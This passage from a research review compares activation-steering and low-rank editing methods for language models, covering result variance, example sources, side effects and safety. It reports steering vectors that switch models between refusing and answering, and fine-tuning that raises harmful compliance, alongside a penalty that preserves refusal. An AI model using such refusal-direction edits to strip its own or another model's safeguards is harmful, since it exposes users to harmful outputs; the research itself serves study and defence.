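| Mean-difference vector | 0.03 | 0.04 | 147% |
| Vector from randomly shuffled labels | −0.02 | 0.03 | – |

The mean-difference vector's results vary very little in absolute terms only because the vector has almost no effect here. Their deviation is about the same as that of results from a vector computed from shuffled labels. LoReFT's results vary more in absolute terms but much less relative to the size of its effect.

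When someone trains an edit for one concept, which method looks better can still depend on the sample. LoReFT leads LoRA by 0.14 on average, and if their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.16. On a typical concept, LoRA would then score higher in roughly one trial in five. Averaging over 50 concepts shrinks such errors by a factor of about seven, so a benchmark of that size can still rank methods reliably.

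### The source of the examples

Examples from different sources can give consistently better or worse vectors, while samples from the same source differ only by chance. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this on refusal in *Genesis Steering*, using two models built from Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven safety datasets, they computed a mean-difference vector from 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers. They then measured the share of prompts for which some strength of the vector switched the model between refusing and answering without ruining the text.

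On Tülu-3-8B, this share ranged from 73% to 99% depending on the dataset. The number of examples mattered much less. Ten random samples of 256 examples from the combined datasets gave 94.9% to 98.1%, averaging 96.6%, and the whole collection of about 10,000 gave 97.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random samples averaged 94.3% and the whole collection gave 95.0%.

For refusal, the source of the examples mattered more than their number once there were 128 on each side. The experiment doesn't cover smaller sets, where noise should matter more. The measure is also lenient, because a vector counts as successful if it works at any strength. Most scores are close to 100%, so more data has little room to improve them.

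On Tülu-3-8B, vectors from the model's own fine-tuning data averaged 6.6 points higher than vectors from other datasets, but almost all of that lead is due to one outside dataset that scored poorly. The same fine-tuning datasets had a larger lead, 9.0 points, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of them. Bodin and colleagues had expected the best examples to come from a model's own fine-tuning data, but these datasets seem to be good sources for other reasons.

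A mismatch between the two sets of examples used to compute a vector can do more damage than a small sample. One automatic selection rule chose 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers, but the two sets drew on the source datasets in very different proportions. One dataset supplied 41 of the refusals but only 5 of the helpful answers. The resulting vector partly encoded the difference between datasets and worked on only 48.9% of prompts.

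### Random seeds and settings

The same examples always give the same mean-difference vector because it has no random starting values, whereas a trained edit can vary from run to run. Yang and colleagues used a fixed seed, so their figures for trained methods don't show this variation. It can be large, as it was for LoRA on ListOps in Adila and colleagues' runs. Lai and colleagues averaged over five settings in their comparison with 200 examples, which hides how much each rival method's results varied across those settings.

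| What varies | Studies that measured its effect |
|---|---|
| Task or behaviour | Bas and Novak (50 behaviours), Robertson and colleagues (20 concepts) |
| Sample of examples | Yang and colleagues (five samples of 24), Bodin and colleagues (ten samples of 256) |
| Random seed | Adila and colleagues (five runs), Wu and colleagues in *ReFT* (two to five seeds) |
| Settings | Robertson and colleagues (layer and strength), Bas and Novak (strength), Yang and colleagues (strength) |

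Robertson and colleagues also repeated their searches with three seeds, but those seeds changed the order in which the search tried settings, not the steering vector.

SteerScope uses one strength per method for all concepts when it measures the effect of training data. If the best layer and strength depend on the concept, this puts fixed vectors at a disadvantage against LoReFT and LoRA, which Yang and colleagues ran without choosing a strength. Single-layer methods always edit layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. With the same training settings, a steering vector trained with ordinary next-token loss gained 0.36 on the smaller model and 0.06 on the larger. This difference could come from the depth of the edit as much as from the size of the model.

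Yang and colleagues also took edits trained on English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, LoReFT kept 79% of its gain, LoRA 92% and the mean-difference vector 46%. On the larger model, the figures were 80%, 94% and 88%. With most methods, the model expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but its answers were less relevant to the question.

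### Side effects on general ability

Eleven of SteerScope's measures track side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and safety. Yang and colleagues express the loss on each measure as a share of that measure's range, then average the eleven shares.

No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more damage on this average. The strongest activation methods were the rank-1 edits trained to copy a prompt, which raised concept expression by 1.20 and 1.30 points on the two models and caused average damage of 11% and 12% of each measure's range. The finding about prompting hardly depends on weighting the measures equally. When the researchers drew a million random sets of weights, it held for more than 99% of them, or about 90% when a few measures carried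 nearly all the weight.

On the larger model with English prompts, the changes in the three AxBench scores were:

| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Rank-1 edits trained to copy a prompt | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| LoRA | +0.82 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| LoReFT | +1.23 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| ReFT-r1 | +1.24 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Mean-difference vector | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |

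LoReFT and ReFT-r1 expressed the concept about equally strongly, but ReFT-r1 lost more than twice as much relevance as LoReFT. LoReFT lost twice as much relevance as LoRA but expressed the concept more strongly.

Some of the lost relevance probably comes from the training data. The model that wrote the example answers was told to include the concept even if the result was not fully coherent, so an edit that fit those answers well would also learn to stray from the question. The test is therefore weak evidence about low-rank edits trained on ordinary tasks. LoFiT, for example, lost no general knowledge after training on TruthfulQA. But varying the edit's strength with the input doesn't remove the problem, since CLAS still performed worse on unrelated tasks.

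### Safety behaviour after harmless training

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it comply with harmful requests more often. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, medical questions and general instructions, then ran three safety tests. After LoRA training on any one of these kinds of data, the model complied with 33% to 40% of harmful requests.

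Their alternative is a LoReFT edit with a penalty added to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ|P(new h − h)|²

P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along directions the original model uses when it refuses. Training does not penalize edits in other directions, so the model can still learn the task. After this training, the model complied with 3.5% to 5.5% of harmful requests, and its accuracy on the new tasks was about two points lower than with LoRA.

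This comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary low-rank edit would have been safe, because it changes both the type of edit and the penalty. A separate experiment suggests that safety depends on the penalty rather than the type of edit. Without the penalty, harmful compliance rose from 7% to 41% during training. With λ = 0.1, it rose only to 12%, while task performance fell from 78.1% to 77.2%. However, Asif and Amiri don't state whether the training data in that experiment were harmless or how much the results varied between runs.

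Freezing the weights does not guarantee safety, because an activation edit can push activations along the same directions that a weight update would. The change an edit makes is easy to measure and penalise where it occurs. However, the penalty covers only the edited layers, and later layers could still turn a permitted change into one that affects refusal.
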